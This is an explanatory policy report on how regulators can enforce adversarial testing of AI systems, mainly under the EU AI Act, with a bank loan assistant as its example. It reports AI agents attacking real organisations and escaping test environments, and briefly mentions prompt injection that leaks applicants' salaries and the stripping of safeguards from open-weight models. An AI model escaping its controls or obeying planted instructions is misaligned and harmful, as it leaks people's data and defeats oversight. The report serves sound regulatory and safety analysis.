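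A developer may also be reluctant to describe an unrepaired weakness to thousands of customers. Schnurr suggests giving the details to an authority or a trusted outsider instead, but the Act does not yet provide for sending them to an authority in place of the customer.

If the supervisor cannot finish its investigation because it lacks information about the model, it can ask the Commission's AI Office for help. The European Commission's *Article 75* requires the office to supply whatever it considers relevant within 30 days. The supervisor still gains no right to attack the model or order its repair. The local firm can itself complain to the AI Office that the American company has broken the rules for models, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

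### When a foreign company refuses or leaves

The AI Act applies to anyone who puts a system or model on the EU market, wherever they are based (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Fines are harder to collect from a company with no office or money in the EU, so the Act makes many foreign providers appoint a representative there. South Korea has had a similar rule for large foreign AI companies since January 2026.

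Two Italian cases show how far one country can enforce its rules against foreign AI companies. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy, made changes including clearer information for users and an age check, and restored the service about four weeks later. In January 2025 the authority questioned the companies behind DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, which replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The authority ordered a block and the app disappeared from Italian app stores, but anyone could still download the model.

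Neither case was about vulnerability testing, but they suggest that an order works best on a company that wants to keep its customers in the country. A simple version of the company's decision is to stay if:

yearly profit in the country > yearly cost of complying there

Suppose the American company makes €3 million a year in the bank's country. It would probably accept a test that cost €1 million, but not one that cost €5 million. If ten similar countries agreed to rely on the same €5 million test, the cost would be €500,000 per country, and the company would have good reason to stay in all of them. (It might still leave one country to discourage others from copying the rule.)

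A ban also hurts the bank, which would have to replace the model and test the assistant again. The bank could also lose the model without any action by the supervisor, as happened when US export controls made Anthropic shut off Fable 5 for everyone in June 2026. EU financial law already requires banks to plan for losing an outside computer service that supports a critical function. For the loan assistant, the plan might be to use another model or have staff read the applications.

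### From offers of access to legal powers

Until August 2026, even the European Commission relied on companies to grant access voluntarily. The Decoder reported in *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* that OpenAI offered the Commission access to GPT-5.5 Cyber in May, while four or five meetings with Anthropic about Mythos had led to no agreement on access. The UK's AI Security Institute had already tested Mythos without the legal power to require this, so expertise can sometimes get a country more access than its size would suggest. Agence Europe reported that Anthropic did offer access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

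Since 2 August the Commission has been able to demand access to general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out what it can ask for:

- access to a model's parameters, source code and hosting infrastructure, including everything the provider's own employees can use, and more if the evaluation needs it
- the disabling of logs that would record what the evaluators do, which would let them try attacks without revealing them to the company
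- evaluation by outside experts, after checking their contracts with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months

In an urgent case with initial evidence of a breach, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings. It can ask the provider to reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation raises serious concern about it. It can also ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, according to the European Commission's *Article 93*. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with €50 billion in turnover could be fined up to €1.5 billion.

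Neither CAISI nor the UK institute has powers comparable to the Commission's, but the Commission needs enough staff to use its powers. Lawfare cites a Pour Demain report that recommends at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, more than the whole AI Office had in 2026. The Commission says it still prefers to begin with technical discussions with providers. This makes sense when both sides are learning, but it can delay a fix if a company is stalling.

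### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission first used its new powers after the July incidents in which AI models attacked real organisations during tests. The Indian Express reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had told the Commission about their incidents before making them public. By 26 August the Commission had sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026).

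About ten of these requests concerned safety, and the rest concerned copyright and training data. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* reports that the Commission enclosed guidance on how outsiders should evaluate a model. In October, dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) quoted Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, as saying that the recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies. The requests are legally binding, and a misleading answer can itself lead to a fine.

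On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions about how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. Virkkunen said in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) that the companies had filed reports, but the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. This limits what a duty to report incidents can achieve, because companies can't report incidents they haven't noticed.

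The Commission received the companies' replies on 24 November, according to the French technology site KultureGeek. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in early December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month, although they could slip to January. A spokesperson confirmed only that it had asked for information and was assessing the answers.

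In its first four months with these powers, the Commission asked questions quickly but imposed no fines. That is too short a time to judge its enforcement. The inquiries also mainly concern how companies control and test their own models, so even a successful case would not show whether the Commission can make a company fix a jailbreak.

### Whether research before release is exempt

The companies may have a good defence, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. According to the Italian site Punto Informatico, some lawyers conclude that the Act does not apply to models still in testing. A Commission official replied that it would apply once a model got out of its test environment and affected the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

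The official's reading would prevent a company from causing damage outside a test and then calling it research. But it is hard to reconcile with the definition, because a model that breaks out of a test has not gone on sale or been supplied to a customer.

The Commission can also argue that Article 55 requires providers to assess risks from developing their models as well as from selling them. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This argument fits the purpose of Article 55 better, but the company could answer that the article covers only models that meet the definition. The Commission's case would be stronger for any model that was already on sale when the test took place.

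A new testing law could avoid this dispute by stating whether it covers models before release. The dispute does not arise for the bank's assistant, because customers are already using it to apply for loans.

### Secrets and the right to contest a finding

A company accused of breaking the rules must be able to check the evidence, especially when two competent testers can get different results. The Commission's procedure gives the company at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings, in up to 50 pages plus annexes. The company receives the documents mentioned in the findings, with confidential information removed. Outside lawyers and technical experts named by the company can normally see much more of the file, but they may not show it to the company.

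If a finding relied on the record of 10,000 attacks, the company could check whether the grader had counted refusals as successes. Three weeks would be a short time to repeat the test, but the company can ask for more. The Commission can refuse to disclose its internal documents, so the case would be fair only if the Commission cited the test records in its findings.

A national authority could copy most of this procedure for the bank's assistant. It should also be able to order temporary limits during the dispute, such as having staff check every recommended loan. Otherwise, a company could keep using a dangerous system just by appealing.

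### Models that anyone can download

If the local firm downloads an open-weight model instead of renting one, it can examine the parameters, retrain the model and keep the same version for years, and no foreign company can switch it off. But the firm also becomes responsible for repairs, since the developer can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone install it.

The requirement for a written agreement is awkward here too. The European Commission's *Article 25* exempts suppliers of open-source tools and components from this requirement, but not suppliers of general-purpose models. The developer is therefore supposed to have an agreement with the local firm, even if it doesn't know who downloaded its model.

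No authority can find every copy of an open-weight model, but to protect the bank's customers the supervisor only has to reach the copy the bank uses. A duty on the firm and the bank therefore works about as well as it would for a rented model. The duty does nothing about a criminal who removes the safeguards from a private copy and will not submit it for testing. Under Commission guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally becomes its provider only if the change takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original, and removing safeguards takes far less.

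The EU's ban on systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent allows for this limit. When someone gets round the safeguards, the EU expects the provider to make only those corrections that are reasonable given how it released the system, for example as open source.

### Relabelling and restructuring

A company can also avoid a duty by changing what it calls a product or how it organises its work. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) calls this "avoision", meaning conduct on the line between lawful avoidance and unlawful evasion. The paper cites estimates that complying with the AI Act could cost up to €400,000 for some systems, which gives a small software firm a strong incentive to avoid the Act's requirements.

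Applied to the loan assistant, their main examples would look like this:

1. The bank has a loan officer approve every recommendation, and the firm claims that the assistant only gives advice.
2. The firm runs the assistant outside the EU, where an employee reads its output and sends the bank a personal opinion.
3. The firm calls the first year of lending a research project.
4. The firm sells the product as a general-purpose model that happens to be useful for loans.

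The first argument is unlikely to work, because the Act treats a system that profiles people for credit as high-risk even when a person makes the final decision. The second is harder for the supervisor to answer. The Act covers foreign systems whose output people use in the EU, but the firm could argue that the bank used only the employee's opinion. The third would be hard to defend once real customers owed money.

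A firm could try to avoid the testing duty by relabelling its product as general-purpose, because general-purpose models face fewer requirements. But a bank that turns a general-purpose product into a loan assistant can itself become the provider of a high-risk system. The duty would then move to the bank, which the supervisor already inspects.

These are predictions more than findings, because Yew and colleagues had little evidence of companies avoiding the AI Act, which was still new. They relied on examples from other fields, such as Japan's killing of about 330 whales a year under an exemption for scientific research. A legislature could still make avoidance harder by defining the duty by what a system is used for and who relies on it, whatever the seller calls it.

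### Several regulators for one flaw

If the American company sold the finished loan assistant itself, the AI Office would normally be the only authority that could supervise the company under the AI Act, because the same company would have developed both the model and the system. The national supervisor would still oversee the bank. If it suspected the company of a breach, it could ask the AI Office to investigate, and the office would have up to four months to announce whether it would act. Four months is a long time to leave customers exposed, so the supervisor would probably have to limit the bank's use of the assistant before then.

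Other laws may also apply. If a planted instruction made the assistant reveal applicants' salaries, the bank would normally have 72 hours to tell the data protection authority, and it might have to tell its financial supervisor sooner. The Commission can use more than one law against the same product. In January 2026 it opened a case about the chatbot Grok under the Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026).

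When regulators' responsibilities overlap, one may notice what another missed, but several could also order tests of the same weakness or demand conflicting repairs. The EU tells its authorities to avoid inconsistent enforcement. For a testing duty, they could put one authority in charge of each system and have the others accept its test report unless they needed information the report didn't cover.

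### Federal override in the United States

American states have a different problem, because Congress can override their laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Under the order, some states could also lose broadband funding. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration still needs a court to strike it down or Congress to override it.

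A US state has some power over companies based elsewhere. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California rule on how farmers must keep pigs whose meat is sold in the state, although nearly all the farms were outside it. A state could similarly try to require vulnerability testing of any AI loan assistant used there, but a court could still find that the rule burdened interstate trade too heavily or conflicted with federal law.

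Companies reasonably complain about having to pass 50 different tests, and one good federal test would be cheaper and probably better. But if Congress stopped states from regulating AI security without creating a federal test, the bank's customers would have less protection than before. Congress could avoid this by overriding state testing rules only once a federal duty covered the same systems.

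### What a smaller state can use

A country that can't give orders to a foreign developer can still set conditions for the organisations within its borders. Governments have tried most such conditions for ordinary computer security, but much less for attacks on AI.

| Tool | What governments have tried |
|---|---|
| Public procurement | The US government's approval programme for cloud services has required yearly penetration tests. With AI, Australia banned DeepSeek from official devices in 2025, which excluded a product without setting a test. |
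| Licences for an industry | The EU and New York require regular security tests from financial firms, but neither specifically requires attacks on their AI models. |
| Duties on deployers | India's yearly audit guidelines cover the systems organisations use, with one sentence on AI. |
| Recognition of foreign tests | Singapore and Finland have recognised each other's security labels for smart devices since 2021. No country seems to have a similar arrangement for attacks on AI systems. |

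Procurement is the easiest measure to introduce, because a government can require testing in its contracts without a new law. But a small state buys too little to influence a large developer, and the same weakness limits the American proposal to tie federal contracts to approval. Even if several states bought together, the requirement would not cover a private bank's system unless the bank used the same product.

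A sector licence works much better for the bank. A bank that wants to keep lending in the country has to obey its supervisor, who already has inspectors and can restrict how the bank uses the assistant. The Digital Operational Resilience Act also gives a bank and its supervisor rights to inspect suppliers that support critical functions, and requires those suppliers to cooperate with the bank's advanced penetration tests. In November 2025 EU supervisors placed 19 technology suppliers under direct oversight, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. If the local firm rents its model through one of them, regulators already have access to part of the supply chain. Most industries have no comparable supervisor, and the furniture shop has no sector supervisor of any kind.

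A general duty on deployers would cover the shop, but the shop knows less about AI than the bank and can't examine its model either. Suppliers might respond by commissioning one good test and giving the report to every customer, or they might write contracts that make the customer responsible for everything. A law could prevent the second outcome by requiring suppliers to provide a recent test report, so that deployers had to test only what they had added or changed.

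Recognising foreign tests would save the most money, and experience with ordinary products is fairly encouraging. About 30 countries recognise security certificates for computer products under the Common Criteria arrangement, though generally only up to a basic level of scrutiny. The AI Act allows similar recognition of assessors from countries that have an agreement with the EU. For a language model, the authority would need the full report, not just a certificate, because the result depends on the model version, the safeguards and the attacks used. The bank's supervisor could then accept a foreign test of the model and have local testers focus on payslips in the local language and the bank's own checks.
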